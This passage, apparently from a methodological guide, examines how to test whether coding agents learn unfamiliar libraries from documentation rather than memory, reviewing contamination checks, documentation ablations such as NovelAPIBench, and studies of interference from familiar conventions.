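If a model does well on tasks from before its training cutoff and badly on later ones, memory is a possible explanation. This check requires only the task dates and a reliable cutoff date. Liang and colleagues ran a version of it on newer issues from the same 12 projects as the original benchmark, mostly from after that benchmark's collection date. The overlap between Claude 4 Opus's functions and the real repairs fell from 34.9% on the original issues to 18.2% on the newer ones. Some of the newer issues may have predated the model's cutoff, so the comparison is partly between famous tasks and obscure ones.

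The main weakness of such comparisons is that newer tasks may be harder. To address this, Chen and colleagues changed how each task looked but kept the underlying problem the same. Their software reworded the issue, renamed the project's files and functions, reordered the code, and rewrote the code near the fault without changing its behavior. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. If a model relied on memory, these changes should make it do worse on old tasks but not on new ones.

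The four changes lowered GPT-5.4-mini's pass rate on SWE-bench Verified from 46.8% to 35.6%. Three other models lost between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points, but the model that lost 14.4 ran only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming lowered pass rates more than the other changes did. On 110 tasks from after its release, GPT-5.4-mini scored 17.27% both with and without the changes.

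This pattern fits the memory explanation, but 17.27% of 110 tasks is only 19. If the changes had lowered the model's pass rate by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have passed about 14 or 15. Chance could hide a difference that small, so a larger set of recent tasks would make the result much more convincing.

The agents also took more actions after the changes. On one Django task, an agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, and submitted the same repair both times. On SWE-bench Verified, agents used most of the extra actions to find the relevant code. Memory can therefore reduce the number of actions without changing the pass rate, which matters if a tester counts actions to measure how efficiently an agent learns.

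### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to look for the library in the training data, but few model developers publish theirs. Searching for exact duplicates is fairly simple, because the software only has to look for long runs of identical text, such as 13 consecutive words. This search would find a copy of tally's documentation, but not a paraphrase, a translation into another programming language or a renamed copy of the code.

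In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for what they call semantic duplicates, training items that look different from a test item but contain the same problem or the key to solving it. For example, two Python functions in one pair both flatten nested lists, but they share hardly any text because one uses a stack and the other calls itself.

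The researchers studied Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They took all the data from the later stages of its training and a random 1% of the rest, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. They converted each piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. For each test item, a language model judged whether up to 100 of the closest matches from each dataset were duplicates. The researchers checked its judgments against 190 hand-labelled pairs and found that it rarely accepted a false duplicate but missed a fair number of real ones.

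The search found semantic duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. It also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, even though Olmo's developers had tried to remove such items. They have since fixed the error. Standard filters removed few of the semantic duplicates. The best single filter caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together caught 0.57% of the MBPP duplicates.

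A semantic search of the training data for a library like tally should target the ways it differs from other table libraries, especially in combination. A search for tally's general purpose would find duplicates everywhere, because thousands of programs group and rank rows. Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models, so they have to rely on the other checks.

### When exposure raises scores

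Finding a duplicate does not show that it helped the model. Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether duplicates help by fine-tuning Olmo 3 (training it further on selected material). They split each benchmark in half, trained the model on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both halves.

On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form, accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, whether the duplicates were exact or semantic. The researchers call this shallow generalisation because the gain extended to unseen MuSR items but not to a related set of detective puzzles. However, the detective puzzles are a poor control, because Olmo 3 scored close to random guessing on them before and after training. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped, and one type lowered scores.

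The results for Python exercises are the most relevant to libraries. HumanEval, the control here, is another set of short exercises:

| Training material | MBPP, half with duplicates | MBPP, other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46.4% | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

Training on exact copies mainly helped on the half of MBPP that was copied. Semantic duplicates helped on both halves and on HumanEval, so the model seems to have learned something about programming that it could use on other problems. The gain on the other half of MBPP is uncertain, though, because the standard errors are between three and four percentage points. Training on texts that were similar but not duplicates had little effect.

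The researchers also tested a more realistic proportion of duplicates. From the MBPP search, they estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They applied this rate to MuSR by replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary examples with semantic duplicates of half its items. After ten passes through the data, three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the other half than the same models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of this gap arose because the clean version got worse during training. Commercial models train on far more data, and nobody outside the companies knows whether the effect is as large in those models.

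In *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that many kinds of exposure make no difference. They distinguished four cases, in which a model has seen only a test item's input, only its output, both in separate places, or both as a pair. They trained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, from scratch and planted test items in the training data. For two larger models, LLaMA and StarCoder, they took items from the published training data and compared them with altered versions.

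Only paired exposure raised the larger models' scores, by 5.6% to 21.8% on writing code and 6.5% to 18.4% on summarising it. After extensive fine-tuning on the task, the small models showed no significant benefit even from paired exposure. Without that fine-tuning, GPT-2's scores were heavily inflated. The models are old, and the scores measure how closely an output resembles a reference text, not whether the code works.

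The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Semantic duplicates of programming exercises usually contain both a problem and its solution, so they resemble the paired exposure that raised scores in the study by Yang and colleagues. That study also didn't test whether exposure to some items improves performance on others, the most troubling effect that Spiesberger and colleagues found.

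If tally's source code was public before the cutoff but hardly anyone had used it, the model may have learned little about it, as happened with GPT-4 and TorchData. A tester who finds only the source code can reasonably keep the library and rely on a fresh baseline. Tutorials that pair typical tasks with working tally code are a more serious problem, even if they contain none of the test tasks. A tester who finds many such examples should look for another library or change the rules of this one.

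## Varying what the agent is told about the library

Once a tester has an unfamiliar library and a fresh baseline, they can vary what the agent reads about the library. The simplest comparison is between all the documentation and none. Providing only the function names, or the examples without the explanations, shows more precisely which parts the agent needed.

### Measuring the gain

The documentation gain is awkward for comparing models with different baselines. A model that passes 60% of the tasks without documentation can gain at most 40 percentage points, however well it reads. The normalised gain divides the gain by the room for improvement, with both scores in per cent:

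```
normalised gain = (with − without) / (100 − without)
```

For the earlier example of 80% with tally's page and 10% without it, the normalised gain is 70/90, or 78%. The physicist Richard Hake popularised the same formula in the 1990s for comparing physics courses whose students started with different amounts of knowledge.

The tests of the young language Cangjie in *Bridging the Knowledge Void* show why this matters. Three models wrote Cangjie programs for 155 short exercises, first from memory and then as agents that could search the official documentation and run code:

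| Model | From memory | With documentation and tools | Gain (points) | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.23% | 63.23% | 60.00 | 62% |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.74% | 73.55% | 65.81 | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.16% | 81.94% | 36.78 | 67% |

By the plain gain, Claude learned far less than the others. By the normalised gain it did about as well, and the difference comes from its high baseline. (That baseline also suggests that Cangjie was not very new to Claude.)

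The normalised gain is erratic when the initial score is close to 100%, since a rise from 95% to 97% counts as a gain of 40%. It also does not show any harm that the material does. Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 tasks without documentation. With documentation, it passes 34 of the 60 it had failed, but fails 4 of the 40 it had passed. Its score rises to 70, a normalised gain of 50%, but the documentation helped on 57% of the tasks it had failed and hurt on 10% of those it had passed.

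Irrelevant documentation can lower a model's score. In *To See is Not to Master*, a small Qwen model passed 85.4% of ordinary Python exercises on its own, but only 59.0% when a search tool added pages about a graphics-processor library that the exercises did not need. Testers should therefore report how many tasks the agent passed only with the material and how many it passed only without it, as well as the net gain.

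Either form of gain is better evidence than a single score. A pass rate of 70% could reflect easy tasks, recall or general skill at Python. These factors stay the same when the same agent attempts the same tasks with and without some material, so a difference in pass rate too large to be chance must come from the material.

The tester can also predict where the difference will appear. If an agent relies on tally's page, it should write programs that return uncomputed plans when the lines about `settle()` are deleted.

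### One kind of material at a time

NovelAPIBench applies this method most thoroughly. In 21 Python libraries, Liu and colleagues found 2,600 functions and classes that were new or had a changed signature since December 2023. (They ignored changes that affected only the stated types of parameters.) For each one, their software tried to assemble a bundle of four parts:

- the name and parameters, with types, default values and a short explanation of each parameter;
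- up to three usage examples, which GPT-5-mini wrote from the documentation;
- a prose description of what the function does and how it works, typically about 300 words;
- the source code, with its explanatory comments for users removed.

This worked for 1,893 of them. GPT-5-mini then wrote tasks in which a model has to fill a gap in a program. The task text describes what the missing code should do but never names the target function.

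Each task had to pass three filters. The first two, described earlier, require that the reference solution works and that the tested model fails three times without help. The third requires GPT-5-mini to succeed at least once in three attempts with the whole bundle. For the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the three filters left 1,670 tasks on 856 functions and classes. The third filter removes broken tasks, but it also makes the documentation look more helpful than it is, because GPT-5-mini has already solved every remaining task with that same bundle.

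To catch programs that bypass the target function, the test software wraps the function in a recorder before running the model's program. The recorded calls must also match those of the reference solution. The software usually compares the calls' return values or arguments, but for 13.1% of tasks it can check little more than whether a call took place. It does not compare the program's final output with the reference, so a program can pass despite a mistake after the call. It may also reject a valid solution that uses the function differently.

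Failures fall into six types:

| Failure | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Wrong function | The program calls something else, invents a function or does the work by hand |
| Wrong import | The program refers to the right function but looks for it in the wrong place |
| Wrong syntax | The program is not valid Python |
| Wrong parameters | The function rejects the arguments, for example because of an unknown name |
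| Wrong shape or type of data | The arguments have the right names, but the data inside them has the wrong structure |
| Wrong logic | The call is acceptable, but the code around it is faulty |

Simple rules assign the obvious cases and GPT-5-mini judges the rest. Its labels matched those of human annotators about 84% of the time.

Liu and colleagues then gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B different parts of the bundle and let it make one attempt at each task:

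| Material supplied | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| Description | 3.2% |
| Name only | 20.4% |
| Name and parameters | 43.0% |
| Source code | 50.0% |
| Examples | 67.2% |
| Name, parameters and examples | 69.5% |
| Everything | 71.4% |

The pass rate with descriptions alone was only 3.2%, probably mainly because the model didn't know which function to call. One description printed in the paper explains an audio filter at length without naming the function, and only 14.0% of the programs the model wrote from descriptions alone contained a call to the target function. Adding the description to the name and parameters raised the pass rate from 43.0% to 46.9%, which is a fairer measure of the description's value.

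This also helps explain an apparent conflict with older work. In 2023, Patel and colleagues found that models could use an unfamiliar library from plain descriptions or raw source code, without demonstrations. Their descriptions were paired with function names, so the models knew what to call.

Function names and parameter information reduced different kinds of error. Without any material, the model chose the wrong function in 83.1% of tasks. Giving it only the function's name cut this to 41.9%. Many programs then called the right function with the wrong arguments, and information about the parameters reduced those errors from 19.4% of tasks to 6.6%. Examples help with both kinds of error, since a line of working code contains the function's name and a valid set of arguments.

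Adding a function's name and parameters to the examples helped more when a familiar function had changed than when the function was entirely new. For new functions, the score was 68.5% with examples alone and 69.1% with the name and parameters added. For functions with a changed signature, it rose from 61.2% to 71.4%. A full parameter list has to include the changed parameter, which an example may not use. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in all six models they tested.

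All six are small, open models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and they wrote their answers without running any code. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 80.0% with examples and 84.8% with everything, so size raised the scores, but examples were still the most useful single kind of information. These absolute scores are weak evidence about current agents. The ranking of the kinds of information might also change for an agent that can run code, because it can produce its own examples by trying calls.

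### Finding the right page

In these experiments the model received exactly the material it needed, but developers and agents rarely do. When Liu and colleagues had a search tool pick five passages from the documentation of many functions in the same field, the score in the full-information condition fell from 71.4% to 51.0%.

Part of the loss came from searches that missed the target function. But on 960 tasks where the search found it under all four main conditions compared, the model scored 6.4 percentage points lower when it got the full material through search than when the researchers supplied it directly. The search tool split long documentation into passages, and a search counted as finding the function if it returned just one of them, so the model may have received only part of what it needed. The passages about other functions may also have misled it. A tester could separate these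 explanations by supplying the complete page for the target function along with four irrelevant pages.

Further training helped models apply the material. On 348 tasks with unseen functions, the untrained Qwen model passed 71.3% with the full bundle. It passed 82.8% after ordinary training on solved tasks and 85.3% after training that also included documentation, some of it irrelevant. Without the bundle, neither trained version passed more than 2.3%. Training also reduced the share of programs that did the work by hand from 6.9% to 0.3%, so part of what the model learned was to use the function it had just read about.

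### Failing with the answer on the page

*To See is Not to Master* looks more closely at models that fail despite having the right information. Its two benchmarks use ndonnx, a library for building machine-learning models, and numba-cuda, a library for programming graphics processors, both first released in 2024. Each ndonnx task needs about five functions, and each numba-cuda task needs about seven. In one condition, the models received the signature and a clear description of every function they needed.

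The help was modest. On numba-cuda, LLaMA 3.1's score (70 billion parameters) rose from 35.9% to 44.2%, and DeepSeek-V3's (671 billion) rose from 30.0% to 39.0%. The normalised gain was 13% for both. The baselines were high partly because some tasks don't strictly need the library.

Averaged over three small models on ndonnx, the specifications cut the share of library calls to non-existent functions from 26.3% to 1.6%, but the models' programs still used only 46.9% of the functions that each task required.

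For example, one failed program was meant to multiply an array by a number. The specification of `multiply` requires at least one input to be an ndonnx array, and the model also had the specification of `asarray`, which makes one. The model passed the raw input to `multiply`, and the program stopped with an error. Forgetting `settle()` in tally is the same kind of mistake, because the request doesn't mention the step and the agent has to notice from the documentation that it is necessary.

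CL-bench documents many failures of this kind outside programming. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published this test of learning from context in February. It has 500 texts, each with about four tasks. Experts drew on obscure sources, altered real material, or invented material such as the law of a fictional country. They spent about 20 hours on each text and its tasks.

A language model marks each answer against a list of yes-or-no requirements, nearly 17 per task on average, and the answer has to meet all of them. GPT-5.1, the best of ten models at the time, solved 23.7% of the tasks. It solved hardly any without the texts, so almost all of its successes depended on them.

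One of the texts documents an invented library for controlling delivery drones. A user asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods and demands a function that skips the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly identified that no such function exists. But the workflow it offered left out the airspace request call, which the documentation requires but the user hadn't mentioned, and didn't specify the drone or the destination.

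In July 2026, Zhong, Li and colleagues showed in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* that this pattern is common. GPT-5.1 met 76.0% of the individual requirements but solved only 22.55% of the tasks. In about three quarters of the 281 tasks it failed by a single requirement, it broke a local rule, such as a prescribed label, an order of steps or the handling of a special case, rather than missing a fact. Only 23.3% of such rules could be inferred from the request alone, but 95.5% could be traced to the task and its text.

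Zhong and colleagues tried twelve existing methods for searching, reorganising or checking the material, and none beat plain reading by more than one percentage point. The models did better when they listed the rules that a valid answer must follow, wrote a draft, checked it against the list and repaired it. This raised GPT-5.1's score to 28.14%, the highest in either study, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.1% to 22.3%. Newer models have since replaced both.

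The controls in this experiment are a good model for tests of libraries. Scores fell below those for plain reading when the researchers shuffled the lists of rules, and the improvement disappeared when they used the same amount of computing for general criticism without a list. A tester who finds that agents do better with a page of tally's documentation should run similar checks, such as supplying an equally long page about another library, to see whether the gain came from the extra text or effort.

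### When the agent also gets tools

Evaluations of agents often change several things at once. *KOCO-BENCH* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets tasks from real projects built on recent software frameworks, which are large libraries that provide the structure of a whole program. It includes each framework's documentation, source code and examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own passed 6.1% of the programming tasks. Claude Code, an agent built on the same model, passed 34.2% with access to the frameworks' material and the project's files.

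The 28-point difference may not be due to the documentation alone. Claude Code could also search, run its code and try again, and it used about 620,000 tokens per task, compared with 1,760 for the model alone. In a proper baseline, Claude Code would have the same tools and project but not the frameworks' material.

Claude Code's results also varied widely around the 34.2% average. It passed 62.5% of the tasks on frameworks for document-search systems, up from none for the model alone, but only 13.6% on frameworks for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), up from 7.6%. Access to tools did not always help. Two open-source agents built on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 4.5% and 3.6%, below the 5.2% the model scored alone. They tended to forget the original requirements and repeat the same tool calls.

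Jiang and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions to test whether models knew the frameworks. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a search tool raised the share of correct answers from 19.6% to 30.3%, while the pass rate on the programming tasks stayed at about 7.5%. The questions and programs covered different frameworks, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, a tester who used only the quiz could easily conclude that the material had worked.

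The Cangjie experiments separate reading from running code more cleanly. Qwen3-Max passed 7.74% of the exercises from memory and 52.90% when it could search the documentation up to five times but not run code. The full agent, which had better ways to browse the documentation and could also run code, passed 73.55%. It passed 53.55% when it couldn't run code. For this model, documentation accounts for roughly 45 points of the improvement and running code for about 20. The same split would be useful for tally, where an agent can learn about `settle()` from an error message even if the page doesn't mention it.

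### Whether examples invite copying

The examples in NovelAPIBench may have helped only because the solutions resemble them, since GPT-5-mini saw the examples when it wrote the tasks. To check this, Liu and colleagues generated new examples that had not been used to make or filter the tasks.

On the tasks where fresh examples could replace the originals, the score with examples alone fell from 67.8% to 61.0%. The original examples had been closer to the answers. In 85.3% of tasks, at least one of them used the same named arguments as the reference solution, compared with 68.2% for the fresh examples. But the score with fresh examples was still 16.5 percentage points higher than with names and parameters, and 10.6 points higher than with source code.

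The exception was again functions with a changed signature. There, fresh examples scored 8 points below the name and parameters.

This check rules out a leak from the examples into the tasks, but the model could still be copying. A fresh example still contains a working call to the target function, and each task has only one target, so the model can often copy the call and change its arguments. The advantage of examples over names and parameters also shrank from 29.8 points on easy tasks to 14.2 on hard ones, where more of the work lies outside the call. This would be expected if copying explained part of the advantage, although hard tasks leave less room for any material to help.

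Researchers have had a similar argument about human language. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tested models on Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The models received a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a small collection of translated sentences. The best model scored 45.8 when translating into Kalamang, on a scale that measures overlap with a reference translation. A person who had studied the same material scored 57.0. These results seemed to show that models could learn a language by reading about its rules.

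Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) disputed this in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* A grammar book contains both explanations and many translated example sentences, so they tested the two separately. Nearly all of the improvement in translation came from the example sentences. Grammatical information helped on other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was grammatical.

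The comparison with code is imperfect, because a translation can earn partial credit for familiar fragments, while a program usually has to be exactly right. But the dispute shows that you can't tell from a score obtained with a whole book or documentation site whether the model used the rules. It also shows that the answer depends on the task, since an agent will appear to need only examples if most tasks resemble them.

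### Combinations that no example shows

The remedy is to set tasks whose solutions combine operations in a way that no example does. Such tasks are realistic, since a library with 20 operations has 190 possible pairs and few documentation pages illustrate them all. Suppose the makers of tally add an operation:

```
.skip(n)              leaves out the first n values; the others keep their positions

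Example: all prices except the highest in each category
    pour(items, "category").rank("price").skip(1).settle()
```

The page now has one example with `at` and one with `skip`, but none with both. The task supplies a plan called `rest`, from which somebody has already removed the largest total in each region, and asks for the second-largest of the totals that remain. In the north, the remaining totals are 70, 40 and 10, so the right answer is 40:

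```python
rest = pour(shops, "region").rank("total").skip(1)

rest.at(3).settle()    # north 40, south 50: correct
rest.at(2).settle()    # north 70, south 60: assumes new positions after skip
```

To write the first version, an agent has to combine two rules, that positions count from one and that values keep their positions after `skip`. Neither example provides the number 3. Python's lists don't help either, because they renumber the remaining items when a program cuts off the beginning.

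A low score on such tasks might only mean that they are hard. To find out, the tester can prepare a second version of the page with the same rules and the same number of examples, but with one example that uses `skip` and `at` together on different data. The same agent then attempts the same tasks with each page, in separate sessions.

Suppose the agent passes 5% of tasks without any page, 70% with the page that lacks the combination, and 85% with the page that shows it. The page that lacks the combination then provides 65 of the 80 points gained from documentation, or 81%. For an agent that mostly adapts examples, that share would be much smaller.

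The specifications in *To See is Not to Master* come close to such a test. They described each function separately and contained no examples of use, so the models had to work out how to combine functions themselves. With these specifications, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passed 52.6% of the ndonnx tasks but only 25.0% of the numba-cuda tasks. When the researchers replaced the specifications with four worked solutions to similar tasks, the same model's score rose to 31.0% on numba-cuda but fell to 41.9% on ndonnx. Examples therefore don't always work better than rules, even for a small model, although here a search tool chose the examples, while the specifications were exactly the ones each task needed.

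With agents, the tester also has to make sure that the combination is absent from everything the agent can see. A library's own test files often contain dozens of combinations that its documentation leaves out, and an agent that can open the library's folder will find them. Earlier tasks in the same session can also reveal a combination. An agent that can run code may try `rest.at(2).settle()`, see 70 and correct itself. That is a legitimate way to learn the rule, but it doesn't show that the agent understood the page, so the tester should run the tasks both with and without code execution.

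## Libraries that contradict what the model expects

When a new library behaves like a familiar one, recall and learning produce the same code. Both tally and pandas group rows by column name, so an agent that writes `"region"` in the right place may have read about this on tally's page or remembered it from pandas. The rest of the third-largest task can show whether the agent recalled or learned, because tally counts from one and delays its computation, while pandas does neither.

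An agent's wrong answer can also help show why it failed. For the northern shops, with totals of 90, 70, 40 and 10, an agent that follows the page returns 40, and one that follows its pandas habit returns 70. An agent that returns 10 has also failed, but not by following pandas. It may have added one to a position that was already right. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), which studies conflicts between a model's memory and its prompt, similarly sorts answers by whether they match what the model remembers, what the prompt says, or neither.

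Since an agent that can run code may repair such errors, the tester should keep the first draft as well as the final program.

### Four versions of one library

An agent may do worse on a library that breaks with convention because its knowledge of familiar libraries interferes, because the new rules are harder, or because it has trouble with the unfamiliar names. A tester can separate these explanations by building four versions of the library, one for each combination of familiar or invented names with conventional or changed behaviour.

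The table shows how the solution to the third-largest task ends in each version. `nth` is the pandas name for picking a position within each group. `compute` comes from Dask, a library for very large tables that also delays computation.

| | Conventional behaviour | Changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar names | `.nth(2)` | `.nth(3).compute()` |
| Invented names | `.at(2)` | `.at(3).settle()` |

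Each version comes with a page that states its rules, and the agent attempts the same tasks with each version in separate sessions. Suppose it gets these pass rates:

| | Conventional behaviour | Changed behaviour | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar names | 95% | 50% | 45 points |
| Invented names | 85% | 75% | 10 points |

```
interference = (95 − 50) − (85 − 75) = 35 points
```

With invented names, the changed rules lower the agent's score by 10 points, which estimates how hard the rules are when the names don't suggest pandas. With familiar names, the same rules lower the score by 45 points, and the extra 35 are the interference. The subtraction also removes the effect of having to learn new names, because that lowers both scores in the bottom row. General skill at Python affects all four scores, so it also mostly cancels out.

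The estimate is less precise than any of the four scores. With 100 tasks per version, and treating the scores as independent, its standard error is

```
√((0.95×0.05 + 0.50×0.50 + 0.85×0.15 + 0.75×0.25) / 100) = 0.078
```

or about 8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from roughly 20 to 50 points. An interference of 10 points would be hard to detect with so few tasks.

The subtraction is also valid only if the effects of changed rules and invented names add up, which is doubtful when a score is close to 100%. Suppose the changed rules lower the pass rate from 98% to 90% with familiar names and from 60% to 45% with invented ones. The formula gives 8 − 15 = −7 points, as if familiar names had helped. But failures rose fivefold with familiar names, from 2% to 10%, and by only about a third with invented names, from 40% to 55%. It's safer to choose tasks on which no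 version has a pass rate near 100%.

Even a good estimate leaves out some interference. In the first tally example, one agent wrote `.at(2)` without `settle()` even though tally's names are invented. It could tell from the description that tally was a table library and fell back on pandas. The tester subtracts errors like this as part of the 10 points, so the 35 points measure only the interference that familiar names add. To see how much interference the estimate leaves out, the tester can count how often the agent returns the second-largest total when the names are invented.

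### Altered rules and swapped functions

The best-known test of an altered convention makes the same change as tally, numbering positions from one instead of zero. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) asked models to write programs in ThonPy, an invented language that is otherwise identical to Python. The tasks came from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, and the change affected the reference solutions to 53 of them. On those 53, GPT-4's pass rate fell from 82.5% in Python to 40.5% in ThonPy. On all 164 it fell from 87.4% to 68.2%, a drop less than half as large, because the change did not affect most of the tasks.

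GPT-4 mostly understood the new rule. It correctly answered 90.9% of simple questions about ThonPy, such as the value of `"qrstu"[4]`. But in a related test, where it read finished programs and predicted their output, reasoning step by step, it was right in 73.5% of cases under Python's rules and 24.8% under ThonPy's. The weaker GPT-3.5 correctly answered only 25.9% of the simple questions, so it may have failed on the longer programs because it never grasped the rule.

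Wu and colleagues also found that GPT-4 did better with worked examples and in a more familiar base. In base 9, it got 38.6% of two-digit additions right without examples and 88.4% with 16. When it answered without step-by-step reasoning, it scored 82.3% in base 8, which is common in computing, and only 23.4% in base 9. By the same logic, a library that counts from one departs only mildly from what a model expects, since R and MATLAB also count from one.

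Swapping the names of two functions is a harsher test. Python allows a program to exchange them in one line:

```python
len, print = print, len
```

If a Python program swaps the names `print` and `len`, `print(x)` returns the length of `x` and `len(x)` displays it. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) put swaps like this before 1,000 functions from public projects. They then compared the probabilities each model assigned to the original code and to a version that respected the swap. Every model tested this way gave the original code the higher probability every time. In two model families, OPT and GPT-3, the gap was wider for larger models. Chat models were instead asked to pick the correct program from the two. OpenAI's models picked it less than 4% of the time and Anthropic's 10–18%, while random guessing would score 50%.

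The models in both studies are long out of date. Reasoning models seem less prone to this kind of deterioration, at least when they have more time to reason. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that longer reasoning did very little harm on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition for tasks on which larger models do worse. But that result concerns the effect of longer reasoning and doesn't show how often such models handle a swap correctly.

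In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025), Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues tested later models with a design close to the four-version one. They gave 11 models the complete rules of a small C-like language and asked for the final values of a program's variables. One variant swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that `+` subtracted. Another kept the meanings but replaced the operators with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which models rarely encounter. The best accuracy under the standard rules was about 90%. Changed rules and more complex programs lowered accuracy by as much as 40 to 60 points. Some of that drop comes from the harder programs, so it overstates the effect of the changed rules.

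Unfamiliar symbols can hurt performance more than misleading ones. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) used the same two variants, mostly with small open models. On programs written by people, the median drop was 19 points when symbols exchanged meanings and 32 points when they were replaced with a rare script. A tester who used invented symbols as a neutral baseline would therefore wrongly conclude that misleading symbols helped. The larger drop may be partly due to how models split rare characters into tokens. For the human-written programs in the benchmark of Thimmaiah and colleagues, the median length was 81 tokens in ordinary symbols and 142 in the rare script. Invented names made of common words, such as `pour` and `settle`, largely avoid this problem.

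An experiment with operators can't fill all four cells, because a made-up symbol has no conventional meaning to contradict. An experiment with libraries can, because even a function with a made-up name can violate a convention, such as Python programmers' expectation that positions start at zero.

### Names that mislead

Interference can also come from names alone, with no change in behaviour. In a test called Face/Off, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) gave models the start of a HumanEval solution without the description of the task, and asked them to finish it. The code had its original names, placeholders such as `func0`, or names taken from an unrelated program:

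| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.9% | 65.4% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.2% | 83.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.2% | 58.3% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2% | 89.4% | 57.5% |

Placeholders did little harm, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 even did slightly better with them. Misleading names lowered scores by a further 10 to 32 points compared with placeholders. The names therefore misled the models as well as depriving them of useful hints. In one case, code named `even_odd_count` began to calculate the average distance from the mean, but GPT-3.5 finished it by counting even and odd numbers.

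Following the name was somewhat reasonable, since the models had only a few lines of code and no description. Shen and colleagues also asked models to identify a variable's type when the nearby code determined it. Changing the variable's name then moved accuracy by at most about three points, sometimes upwards. In another task, summarising code, warning the models about altered names reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The study appeared in September 2026, but its models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about current agents.

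The type test suggests that an agent doesn't have to rely on a familiar-looking name such as `nth` if the documentation states plainly that positions count from one. If interference remains after the agent reads this, it is a sign of a more serious problem than a wrong guess from the name alone.

### Changes in real libraries

Real libraries also change in ways that contradict what programmers know about them. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2026) contains 328 tasks based on documented changes in 26 Python libraries. Each task names the library version the code must work with, and hidden tests run the code in that version. Most of the large commercial models passed between 48% and 51% of the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did best, at 55.2%.

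Some failures clearly come from recalling older versions of a library. One task requires a violin plot, a chart of how values are distributed, in version 0.13.0 of the drawing library Seaborn. GPT-4o-mini set the smoothing with the parameter `bw`, which that version had replaced with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. In another task, which uses version 3.0 of the web framework Flask, Claude 3.7 Sonnet called a feature that no longer existed, while Gemini 2.5 Pro used its replacement.

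GPT-4.1 raised its score on the hidden tests from 48.5% to 63.4% after seeing the result of one visible test, including any error message, and trying again. With documentation from a search tool instead, it reached 58.5%. However, the share of its programs that called all the functions in the reference solution rose only from 46.8% to 48.3% after the test feedback, so GPT-4.1 evidently repaired many programs without adopting those functions.

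A score near 50% doesn't measure interference, though. Misra and colleagues chose library versions from 2014 to 2023 that most models would have seen in training, so the benchmark tests whether a model can pick the right version from several it remembers. It also has no matching tasks on functions that stayed the same, so the score doesn't show how many failures the changes caused.

LibEvoBench tracks the functions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy across versions. Cipollone and colleagues scored 13 models separately on stable functions, whose signatures never changed in the versions covered, and on evolving ones. Over several tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3% on stable functions and 86.1% on evolving ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 89.3% and 82.4%. Telling a model which version to use made no measurable difference, but describing what the missing function should do raised accuracy by 10 to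 20 points.

The gap of six or seven points may reflect ignorance as well as interference, because evolving functions include new ones that a model may know little about and have no old habit of using. Errors that match another version of the library are better evidence of interference. When Cipollone and colleagues asked models to write out a function's full signature, generally 6–14% of the results were parameters that existed only in other versions. Models rarely chose a function from the wrong version. They tended to fall back on common functions that exist in most versions, which causes no error message. The models in the study had no tools and mostly answered without extended reasoning. In a check on PyTorch, reasoning raised the scores, but the gap still widened for more recent versions.

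The main tests in both benchmarks rely on what models remember. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, put the new information in the prompt, which is closer to learning an unfamiliar library. They collected 270 updates to popular Python libraries and asked 11 small or older models for code that used them. With only a short note about the update, 74.6% of the programs adopted it at least in part, and 42.6% of those ran. With full documentation, 66.4% ran. Asking the models to check their code against the documentation and revise it helped further.

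Among the programs that did not adopt the update, only 16.4% used the old function, while 42.1% left the required function out. Some updates added entirely new functions, so the model had no old version to recall. A tester who attributed every failure after an update to recall of the old version would greatly overestimate interference.

### Obedience, difficulty and the controls

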